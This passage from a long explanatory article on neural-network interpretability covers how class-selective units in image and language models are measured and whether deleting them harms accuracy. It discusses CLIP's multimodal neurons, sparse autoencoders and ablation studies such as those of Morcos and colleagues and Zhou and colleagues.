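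But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 1,182 of them were outside the top 60. They were spread over the whole range of activations, and for 72 of them the unit's activation was zero. The unit was also active for around 120,000 pictures of other things, so only about one in a hundred of the pictures that activated it at all showed a Monarch.

The top 60 pictures don't show that many others also excited the unit, because they make up less than a ten-thousandth of the collection. The selectivity index doesn't show it either, because it compares averages. The unit's mean activation on Monarchs was 39.2, so an index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else. That mean is low because the unit was inactive for more than four-fifths of the collection, and those zeros pull down the average despite the many other pictures that excited it.

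The same thing happened across whole layers. Of the 2,239 units Gale and colleagues analysed in AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 90 per cent of their top 60 pictures came from one class. None met the strict localist standard, under which every picture of one class must excite the unit more than any picture of another class. The unit that came closest responded more strongly to 8 per cent of the Monarch pictures than to any picture of another class. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found units that met the standard in small networks trained to hold several words in short-term memory.

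Gale and colleagues also synthesised 100 pictures for each unit and asked five or six volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. In two hidden layers, fewer than 5 per cent of the units tested got a "yes" from at least 80 per cent of the volunteers. Even when the volunteers agreed, other measures could give a different answer. For one unit, all the volunteers recognised an object, the label was "dogs", and the real picture that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". Network dissection was also unreliable for buses. In three networks, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had a precision below 75 per cent.

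Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. One of their main arguments is that even with the best threshold, about 99 per cent of the pictures that activated the butterfly unit above it didn't show a Monarch. However, only about one picture in 580 shows a Monarch, so even a fairly good detector would produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the airplane unit accepts 85.6 per cent of airplanes and rejects 85.6 per cent of other pictures. Of 500,000 ImageNet pictures, about 1,000 show airplanes, and the unit would accept about 856 of them. It would also accept nearly 72,000 of the other 499,000 pictures, so about 99 per cent of the pictures it accepts would not show airplanes. The butterfly unit's results correspond to a higher balanced accuracy, 91 per cent. The two groups therefore disagree less about how such units behave than about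 how good a unit must be to count as a detector, which Gale and colleagues themselves call a question of terminology.

Gale and colleagues were also stricter than Zhou and colleagues about what a unit could be selective for. The online workers could describe a unit in any words that fitted, while Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's classes. A unit that responded only to a certain wing pattern would fail as a Monarch detector if other butterflies shared the pattern, even though it would be perfectly selective for the pattern. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs. Their results are strong evidence against calling it a Monarch unit, but they don't rule out another simple description.

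### People and their names in CLIP

Concept cells also respond to names, which none of the units described so far has been shown to do. CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the internet, has units that respond to names. One part of CLIP processes the picture and another processes the text, and during training the system learns to match captions to pictures.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the part of the network that processes pictures. One unit in this layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and pictures of the written word "spider". For comparison, they describe a unit in an older image classifier that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

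They found no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for the television series *Friends* that is active for pictures of her. Kubska and Kamiński infer something similar about the original Aniston cell from its response to Lisa Kudrow.

The most careful test was of a unit for Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 pictures that produced many different levels of activation, not just the highest, and labelled them by hand. At activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent of the pictures were related to Trump. The unit also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, which a list of only the top pictures would not show. The 90 per cent figure measures precision, not the share of all Trump pictures that reach that level. The equivalent share was very low for the butterfly unit.

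To estimate how common readable units are, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76 per cent interpretable, with a margin of error from 64 to 88 per cent. Another 18 per cent responded to several different things, each of which made sense alone, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. These results aren't comparable with the few per cent of units that Gale and colleagues' volunteers could name, because Goh and colleagues studied another network, judged the units themselves, used real pictures as well as synthesised ones, and accepted abstract themes such as an art style or a season.

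Even CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of units rather than a dedicated unit for each. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. They also looked for a San Francisco unit, because CLIP could often identify photographs taken there. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that they found none and suggests that the network may encode the city as a direction or in some more complicated way.

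Goh and colleagues decline to call the units grandmother neurons, because the units also respond to associated people and things. Many concept cells do too, which strengthens the resemblance to the brain recordings. The Aniston cell and its best artificial match therefore fall short of being grandmother cells in much the same way.

Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, reports units that respond to both pictures and text in language models trained only on text before researchers connected them to a vision system. CLIP's training, which rewards the network for linking pictures with words, may therefore not fully explain these units.

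### Recent searches

Recent research often studies more than single units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any single number computed from the input, including the activation along a direction or the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

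In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models, with 16 times as many features as the original layer had dimensions. They compared each feature's activations with brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of the same photographs. The features that best matched the brain's face-selective area responded to faces, and similar matches appeared for bodies, scenes, words and food.

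The highest similarity between a feature and a point in the brain was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. But this is the best of a huge number of comparisons, and the average was only 0.24 even when each point was paired with its best feature from any model. The scans also measure blood oxygen in small blocks of visual cortex that contain many cells, so they can't show whether a feature resembles a single concept cell. Mao and colleagues illustrate each feature with its top five pictures, which carries the same risk as the butterfly unit's top 60.

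Knauer and Rodner's 2026 study of TabPFN was again about single units. They gave the network tables of emergency department records and had it predict four outcomes, such as admission to hospital or death there. Then they compared the activations of 2,304 units with the patients' diagnosis codes. For each outcome, they picked one pair of a unit and a code in which the unit was highly selective for the code and ranked high among all units for information about it.

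The selected pair was statistically significant for two of the four outcomes. The highest selectivity, 0.73, belonged to a unit matched with congenital malformations when predicting transfer to intensive care, but according to the published scores, four other units carried more information about that code. In another task, no unit carried more information about transport accidents than the selected one, but its selectivity was only 0.30 because it was also informative about other codes. A unit can therefore be fairly selective for a concept without being the most informative about it, or the reverse.

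Among patients with congenital malformations, the inputs most closely related to the 0.73 unit's activation were earlier stays in intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid. None of these is specific to malformations, so the unit may respond to something broader than the code covers. Knauer and Rodner also caution that their significance tests treat units and codes as independent, although the codes form a hierarchy and the units belong to connected layers.

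### What a recording can't show

Like recordings from brain cells, these results don't show how the rest of the network uses a unit's activation. A unit whose outgoing weights were all zero would have no effect on the network's answer, but it could have the same top pictures, IoU and selectivity index as a unit on which every answer depended.

The rotation experiment similarly shows, for a whole layer, that readable units are not necessary for the network's performance. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same answers as before, even though the rotated layer contains 80 per cent fewer detectors.

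A recording doesn't show whether the concept causes the activation or the other way round. In 2020, Bau and colleagues also applied network dissection to a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One unit was active where lampshades appeared, but it could not have been detecting them, because its activation came before the picture existed. Another unit's activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Some pictures had windows even though this unit was inactive, so the network must be able to produce windows without it.

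CLIP also has a finance unit, which responds to piggy banks and to written dollar signs. OpenAI reports that triggering this unit could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. If researchers trigger it by adding a row of dollar signs to the picture, the result doesn't prove that the finance unit caused the misclassification, because the signs would also change the activations of other units. To isolate the unit's effect, a researcher would have to change only its activation, without altering the picture.

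## Deleting units and measuring overall performance

Deleting a unit changes its activation while the picture stays the same, so any difference in the network's answers must come from that unit. Ari Morcos, David Barrett, Neil Rabinowitz and Matthew Botvinick at DeepMind ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They wanted to know why some networks generalise, meaning they do well on new pictures, while others only memorise. They also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest.

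### The networks and the procedure

The experiments used three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The third was a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet, an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses.

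The researchers set units to zero one at a time to measure the importance of each. To measure how much a network depends on its units in general, they used cumulative ablation. They put the units in random order and deleted a few at a time, measuring accuracy after each step, until none were left. They repeated this with ten orders because a single unlucky order could distort the result. In the digit network they deleted units from all layers, and in the other two networks they deleted only feature maps from the last three layers.

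The result is a curve that starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, which is 10 per cent for ten equally common classes. The area under the curve summarises it in one number. Suppose one network's accuracy is 100, 98, 90, 50 and 10 per cent when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its units are deleted. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.73. A network that scores 100, 60, 25, 12 and 10 per cent at the same points has an area of 0.38.

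These curves show accuracy on the training pictures, where all the networks start near 100 per cent. On new pictures, a network trained on shuffled labels would perform at chance even with no units deleted.

### Networks that memorise break sooner

Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of varying fractions of the training pictures, which forced the networks to memorise those pictures. In all three cases, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were deleted than those trained on true labels. However, a network with more shuffled labels sometimes kept its accuracy longer than one with fewer.

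Deleting single units tests only some of the directions in a network, so the researchers also added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to how much each unit's activation normally varies. The networks trained on shuffled labels again did worse, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Shuffled labels are an artificial case. The more interesting experiment used 200 networks with the same layout, all trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels. They differed only in their random starting weights, the order in which they saw the pictures, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. The five that generalised best withstood the deletion of units better than the five that generalised worst.

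The 200 networks fell into separate clusters when plotted together, as if they switched abruptly between two ways of depending on their units. Morcos and colleagues suspected that the training procedure might have caused the clustering, but the relationship between sturdiness and generalisation also held within clusters. They had varied the learning rate to get good and bad networks. A suitable learning rate might produce both sturdiness and good generalisation, so the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

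### Why memorising might make a network fragile

Morcos and colleagues argue from description length, the length of the shortest message that would specify what a network has learned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. If their labels are random, the message has to list every label, which takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. True labels follow patterns, so a much shorter message could specify most of them. A network that memorises random labels should therefore use more of its capacity, and more of its units, so deleting a unit at random is more likely to remove one that the network uses.

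The last step is weak because a network that uses more units doesn't necessarily perform worse when one is deleted. It could use the extra units to hold spare copies. The argument works only if the units in use are also hard to replace.

Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, provide evidence for the first part of the argument. They trained classifiers on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. For each class, they ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by their activation on that class's training pictures, then deleted the most active units first. This time the networks that generalised well fell to chance on the class after fewer deletions than the memorising networks did.

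This reversal fits the description-length argument. If a good network relies on a small group of units for each class, random deletions will mostly miss that group, while deleting the most active units first will hit it immediately. When Zhao and Zhang deleted the least active units first, the good networks kept their accuracy for longer, as expected. The claim that networks that generalise are harder to break therefore applies to random deletions.

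Looking at one training picture at a time suggests a different explanation. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after giving 10 per cent of the pictures wrong labels. They then took 1,000 pictures with wrong labels and 1,000 with correct ones. For each picture, they deleted units one at a time until the network's answer changed, each time choosing the unit that mattered most to that answer while trying to preserve the answers on other pictures. On average, they had to delete 5.1 units for a wrongly labelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one.

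The same network handled both kinds of picture, so total capacity can't explain the gap. The two kinds differ in how many units support each answer. As a rough illustration, suppose the network fails on a picture only when all of that picture's critical units are deleted. Deleting a random 80 per cent of units would remove all five critical units for a memorised picture in 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of cases, and all sixteen for the other kind in about 3 per cent. Real networks fail earlier because other combinations of deletions also do harm, but they would still lose memorised answers first.

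I find this account more convincing than description length alone because it explains why the units in use are hard to replace. But it may not hold for all kinds of memorising. *Finding NeMo* (2024) studies networks that generate pictures from text and sometimes reproduce their training pictures. Switching off one unit was enough to reduce the copying for several prompts, but the most strongly memorised pictures depended on many units in several layers.

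### Dropout and batch normalisation

If networks that depend on a few units tend to generalise poorly, one might train networks to avoid this dependence. Dropout seems like the obvious way to do so. It deletes a random share of the units at each training step and restores them afterwards, so the network has to learn to cope with missing units.

Morcos and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. A memorising network with spare capacity could store the same information in several units, with just enough copies to withstand the share of deletions used in training. If a larger share of units were deleted, the network should be as fragile as before.

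They trained digit networks with dropout shares of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, on true and on fully shuffled labels. Dropout made memorising harder, as networks with more dropout took longer to train on shuffled labels and ended up with worse results. All the networks withstood deletions up to about the share dropped in training. Past that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster, as the copying argument predicts. Among networks trained on true labels, the dropout share made little difference.

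Maini and colleagues also found that ordinary dropout does little to prevent memorising. With a dropout setting of 0.4, their network still gave the assigned wrong label to 99.5 per cent of the mislabelled training pictures. They then changed the method so that some units stayed active for every picture, while each picture also had its own small set of units, active only when that picture came up in training. After training, they deleted all the picture-specific units.

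On CIFAR-10, deleting the units reduced the network's accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and many of the pictures the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Deleting units can therefore improve accuracy on new pictures when those units mostly hold memorised exceptions. Maini and colleagues had set up the network to store exceptions in those units, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks keep them in separate units.

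Batch normalisation had a clearer effect on how well networks withstood the deletion of units. It rescales each unit's values inside the network, using their average and spread over the current batch of training pictures. Engineers use it mainly to make training faster and more reliable. Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without. Those with it withstood deletion consistently and substantially better, although the method does not explicitly train networks to do so.

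### Can deletion replace a test set?

Measuring how well a network generalises normally requires labelled pictures that it wasn't trained on. Calculating the area under the deletion curve requires only training pictures, which would be useful where labels are scarce. Morcos and colleagues tested this measure in two ways.

One use of the area was to decide when to stop training. A network trained for too long starts to memorise the training pictures, and its error on new pictures stops falling even though its error on the training pictures continues to fall. In a network that recognised digits, the area began to drop when the two errors began to diverge.

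The researchers also used the area to choose between training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean that both put the networks in the same order. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It was the most accurate of the 48 in 13 per cent of draws, among the top five in 83 per cent, and among the top ten in 98 per cent. Picking at random would give about 2, 10 and 21 per cent. On average, the chosen setting was about one percentage point less accurate than the best.

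That is a good result, but it covers only one small image dataset and two settings. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test on 324 CIFAR-10 networks, but with individual weights deleted instead of units. Its measure, "prunability", is the smallest fraction of weights a network can keep without its training error rising by more than a tenth.

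They also give a mathematical reason to expect a link. Suppose one can delete a random share α of the weights without raising the training error beyond the set tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap between error on new data and error on training data, for the randomly thinned networks, is then at most

√( [ (1 − α)/2 · ‖w‖² + log(m/δ) + log c ] / [ 2(m − 1) ] ),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m the number of training examples and c the number of values of α tried. The more weights one can delete, the smaller the limit. But for many large networks the limit is too high to say anything, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, so they use it only as motivation.

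In the experiment, networks that could lose more of their smallest weights tended to generalise better. Prunability ranked about 82 per cent of pairs of networks correctly, which gives a Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.65. A measure based on how far the training pictures lie from the boundaries between classes ranked about 90 per cent correctly, a correlation of 0.81, but it takes much more computation.

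The results are less encouraging when broken down by training setting. Among networks that differed only in their dropout rate, the correlation was 0.70, but it was 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width, and near zero for two other settings. Dropout trains a network to tolerate deletions and often helps it generalise. Much of the measure's overall success may therefore be due to differences in dropout. Kuhn and colleagues think a direct causal link between prunability and generalisation is somewhat unlikely.

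Zhao and Zhang reported higher figures when they deleted units in order of activity. They combined two features of the resulting curves in a formula fitted to 72 networks. Its estimates of the gap between training and test accuracy correlated with the true gaps at 0.98. On eight networks left out of the fitting, the squared errors added up to 0.023, which corresponds to a typical error of about five percentage points. But many of these networks had learned partly shuffled labels, which makes the good and bad ones easier to tell apart than in ordinary use. The estimates were also close in a test with true ImageNet labels, but that test had only five networks.

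Other researchers have adopted the area as a measure of generalisation. *AL2* (2020), which proposes an addition to the training objective, reports larger areas for networks trained with it and takes this as a sign that they generalise better. In one comparison, though, two networks with dropout performed about equally well, even though the one trained with the addition had a larger area. The area may reflect an advantage that doesn't yet show in the accuracy, or it may be possible for training to enlarge the area without improving generalisation.

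*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this idea. It reports experiments that deleted filters from networks during training. Networks that lost more accuracy immediately after the deletions tended to have higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability (how little accuracy a network lost after the deletions) and final test accuracy was −0.73 for one type of network and −0.43 for another.

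But these networks kept training after each deletion and could repair the damage. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that the deletions acted as a kind of noise, which pushed the networks towards solutions that small changes don't disrupt. In support of this, setting filters to zero for only 50 training steps and then letting them recover helped as much as removing them permanently. However, deletions that did too much damage made the final network worse.

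### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues' second main result concerns the units that resemble Jennifer Aniston neurons. The batch normalisation experiment had already raised doubts about them. Many feature maps had a high selectivity index in networks without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation substantially lowered selectivity, yet the average map carried more information about the class. The sturdier networks therefore had fewer highly selective units. Batch normalisation changes many things at once, so this alone doesn't show that selectivity makes a network fragile.

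As a direct test, they deleted units one at a time from networks trained on true labels and compared each unit's selectivity index with its importance, measured by how much the test loss rose without it. Test loss is an error score that also counts how confident the network was in the right answer. If selective units mattered most, rankings of the units by selectivity and by importance would agree.

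Selective units were hardly more important to overall performance than other units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the ImageNet network, selective maps were no more important than others. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective maps tended to matter less.

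Depth accounts for some of that negative correlation. Deletions did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and selectivity rises with depth. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When the researchers calculated the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. The later layers, where one would look for a cat unit, showed none.

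Mutual information was also a poor predictor of importance in general, although the two seemed somewhat related in the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

The total size of a filter's weights does help predict its importance. Engineers who shrink networks often remove the filters with the smallest totals, because losing these tends to do the least harm. Morcos and colleagues found that this total was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

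*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed both points with other networks. In AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, deleting any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Deleting more selective units did slightly less damage, and the total size of a unit's weights best predicted the drop in accuracy. Deleting a unit could still greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Leavitt and Morcos mention that Kanda and colleagues also replicated the original finding.

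All of this concerns selectivity for the labelled classes. A unit can also be selective for a feature that many classes share, such as a texture or the angle of an edge. Morcos and colleagues didn't test this kind of selectivity and said their result might not extend to it. There is some evidence that it doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Ukita found that deleting units that respond to edges at one particular angle harmed accuracy more than deleting units with no such preference.

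The KDnuggets article overstates the study's result when it says DeepMind "proved exactly the opposite" of the common wisdom that specialised units matter more than ordinary ones. That would mean specialised units matter less. The article's next paragraph correctly reports "little relationship" between selectivity and importance, a phrase Morcos and Barrett also use in their summary.

Based on the negative correlation and the batch normalisation result, the paper raises the possibility that highly selective units "may actually be harmful", but leaves this as a question for further work. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) similarly says that selective units are no more important than other units, or "perhaps" even less important.

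### What to put in a deleted unit's place

A deleted unit still passes a number to the next layer, such as zero or the unit's average output. In the CIFAR-10 networks, using the average hurt performance more than using zero, even though Morcos and colleagues computed the average separately for every position in a feature map.

A likely reason is that many units output 0 for most pictures. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the pictures and 0 on the rest. Its average is 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 0 gives the next layer the right value for nine pictures out of ten, while fixing it at 1 gives the wrong value for all of them.

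In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, researchers generally expect the reverse. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes this to the way a transformer's components all read from and add to a shared set of running totals. Even a component that is irrelevant to the task may add roughly the same amount every time, and later components are adapted to receiving it. Replacing the component's output with zero removes that amount, while replacing it with the average keeps it. In the paper's experiments, replacement with zero was so disruptive that a cut-down model needed more of the original components to keep working well.

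Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain both cases by separating two kinds of damage. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. The second, "spoofing", occurs when the replacement value misleads the rest of the network, for example by making one input look like another. Only the first kind shows how much the network depends on the component.

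Their solution is to choose the constant that does the least harm. If M(x) is the network's output for input x, and M(x, a) its output when the component is fixed at a, the replacement value is

a* = argmin E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ],

where L measures how far the two outputs differ and E is the average over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can do better. If someone draws the replacement at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore be spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson start from the average activation and improve the constant step by step, much as in training.

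They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone. The model should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11 per cent of the loss with zero and 33 per cent of the loss with the average, so most of the importance measured with zero came from spoofing. These components were whole blocks of the network, much larger than single units, so the percentages may not carry over to the units of an image classifier.

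The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names, which removes little except the information about who is who. The best constant ranked the components much as this reference did, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zero.

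The choice of constant matters for the comparison between selective and unselective units, because Morcos and colleagues fixed every deleted unit at zero. A unit with an activation of 5 for every picture has a selectivity index of 0 and carries no information, but fixing it at zero could do a lot of harm, because the next layer was trained with that input at 5. A highly selective unit is usually near zero anyway, so fixing it there changes little except for its own class. Using zero may therefore make unselective units look more important than they are and hide part of any advantage that selective units have. The size of this effect in the DeepMind networks is unknown, and repeating the comparison with the best constant for each unit would measure it.

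## Deleting units and measuring each class separately

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide severe damage to one of them. Zhou and colleagues based their 2018 reply to the DeepMind paper on this point and recorded each class's accuracy before and after every deletion.

### The bed unit and the waterfall unit

The main example comes from AlexNet, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and tested on 200 pictures of each. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15.

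Because every class has the same number of pictures, the drop in overall accuracy is the sum of the drops for each class divided by 365. The two bed classes contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 point, which is half of the total. The network now recognises 46 fewer of the 200 youth hostel pictures, but the overall drop of 0.2 points alone would make the unit seem dispensable.

Deleting another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responded to trade signs on a white background, and deleting it lowered accuracy most on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes have little in common except that the objects often carry lettering, so a unit can matter to several classes because they share one visible feature.

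For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the place network, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Deleting a more selective unit hurt overall accuracy less, as DeepMind had found, but hurt the worst-hit class more. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both drops in accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) supports the importance of large weights. On CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of units with the largest weights reduced two networks to about chance accuracy, and retraining did not help.

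### Could the largest loss be luck?

Zhou and colleagues summarise each unit by the loss on its worst-hit class. That number is biased upwards because the largest of 365 noisy measurements tends to be inflated by chance.

Deleting a unit that matters to no class in particular can still appear to lower accuracy on some class by chance. As a rough estimate, suppose the deletion turns 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, at random, so that no class truly gets worse. With 200 pictures per class, the measured change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/200), or about 2.2 points. Across 365 classes, the largest drop averages about 2.9 standard deviations, or about 6.5 points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and only 50 test pictures of each, the same assumptions give over 14 points.

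Losses of 23 or 50 points are too large for luck to explain, and luck wouldn't explain why the bed unit's worst-hit classes were places with beds. But the finding that deleting a unit lowered some class by more than ten points in over half of cases is less secure, since part of each loss could be luck.

The better evidence is a control with random directions. Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated back. If **a** is the list of the layer's activations and **v** a random direction of length 1, the result is

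**a′** = **a** − (**a** · **v**) **v**.

In a layer of 256 units, the square of each entry of **v** averages 1/256. If one unit carries all the information about beds, deleting a random direction removes only about 0.4 per cent of that unit's activation, and the network should still recognise bedrooms. If the information is spread evenly over all directions, deleting a unit and deleting a random direction should harm the network equally.

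In both AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer and deeper network, deleting a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than deleting a random direction did. Taking the largest drop over the same classes biases both measurements, so this bias can't easily explain the gap. The bias may differ a little between them, because a deletion that changes more answers also produces more noise. Deleting a unit and deleting a random direction had only slightly different effects on overall accuracy.

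The control therefore supports the claim that single units carry more class-specific information than arbitrary directions do. It doesn't test whether some well-chosen combination of units would carry even more.

Training affects how concentrated this information is. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, or dropout of half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting any single unit reduced accuracy less for the worst-hit classes. Dropout had the stronger effect and left fewer units that matched a concept. The layer before the last convolutional one became more class-specific in compensation, and the network was about two points less accurate.

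### Redundancy

Single deletions can also make a unit look less important than it is, as with the two identical cat units described earlier. Suppose each unit adds 4 to a picture's cat score, and the network outputs "cat" if this score exceeds the picture's dog score of 3. Deleting either unit leaves a cat score of 4, so the output doesn't change. Deleting both reduces the score to 0 and changes the output to "dog". The effects of the two single deletions on the output add up to zero, even though the network needs at least one of the units to recognise the cat.

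Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such pairs in a network for handwritten digits with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Deleting two units together often did more damage than the sum of the two single deletions. Deleting one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes, although it read them correctly when either unit was deleted alone.

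Such a small network has little redundancy, so deleting a single unit could also greatly reduce accuracy. The intact network classified 94.6 per cent of the digits correctly. Deleting one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by over 80 points. Deleting a different unit mostly affected the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, while four of the 20 units had hardly any effect when deleted. The unit with the most specific role was therefore far from the most important one overall, in line with DeepMind's result.

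Meyes and colleagues then deleted groups of filters with similar weights from VGG-19, a much larger image classifier. Grouping by similarity makes sense because similar filters are likely to be copies of each other. In one layer, deleting 25 per cent of the filters did barely more harm than deleting 10 per cent, which suggests that other filters carried the same information. Some classes depended much more than others on particular layers.

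Two units can also be useful only together, which is the opposite of redundancy. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) give the example of two on-off units and two classes, where a picture belongs to the first class if exactly one of the units is on. Each unit is on for half the pictures in either class, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Together the two units determine the class, so deleting either one removes all the information the network had about it.

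### Deleting units layer by layer

Amjad and colleagues also suggest that DeepMind's comparison combined layers that should be considered separately. They trained networks without convolutional layers on digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, ranked the units by how informative they were about the class, and deleted them cumulatively. They averaged the results over 50 networks for digits and clothes and 35 for CIFAR-10.

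One of their rankings used mutual information. Another used a version of selectivity,

max over classes y of D( P(T | y) ‖ P(T) ),

where T is whether the unit is on, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. With ten equally common classes, a perfect cat unit scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because it is always on for cats and on for only a tenth of all pictures. A unit that is on for five of the ten classes scores 1 bit. Mutual information, as calculated earlier, ranks these two units the other way round.

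When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of the digit network together, deleting the least informative ones first did more harm than deleting units at random. Informative units therefore seemed unimportant, as in the DeepMind experiments. Within a single layer, however, deleting the least informative units usually did less harm than random deletion, and deleting the most informative ones usually did more.

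This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose two units in the first layer carry 0.1 and 0.3 bits about the class, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 4 and 8 points. Two units in the second layer carry 0.5 and 0.7 bits, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more informative unit matters more, but across all four units the more informative ones seem to matter less. First-layer units detect general features that individually reveal little about the class, but the second layer can't work without them. Second-layer units are more informative but also more redundant, so deleting one does less damage.

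The DeepMind team had also looked at layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. But they deleted units one at a time for that comparison, and redundancy can hide the importance of single units. Amjad and colleagues deleted whole groups. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 units, the 100 best units were enough for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be deleted before the network lost its ability to classify, so deleting a single unit would have revealed very little about that layer.

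Their result has exceptions. In the second layer of the clothing network, deleting the least selective units did more harm than random deletion. The relationship was also weak in networks with batch normalisation. Amjad and colleagues measured overall accuracy throughout, so their work complicates DeepMind's finding independently of Zhou's argument about single classes.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

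Zhou and colleagues extended their experiment to groups of units by choosing a class and repeatedly deleting the unit whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Averaged over all 365 classes, the first five deletions lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while random deletions had almost no effect. However, if the same pictures are used to choose the units and to measure the drop, part of the measured drop will be due to chance.

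In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a similar test that avoids this problem. They took a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place and used training pictures to rank the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by their importance for each class. They then used other pictures to measure the damage from deleting units. For every class they reported balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50 per cent.

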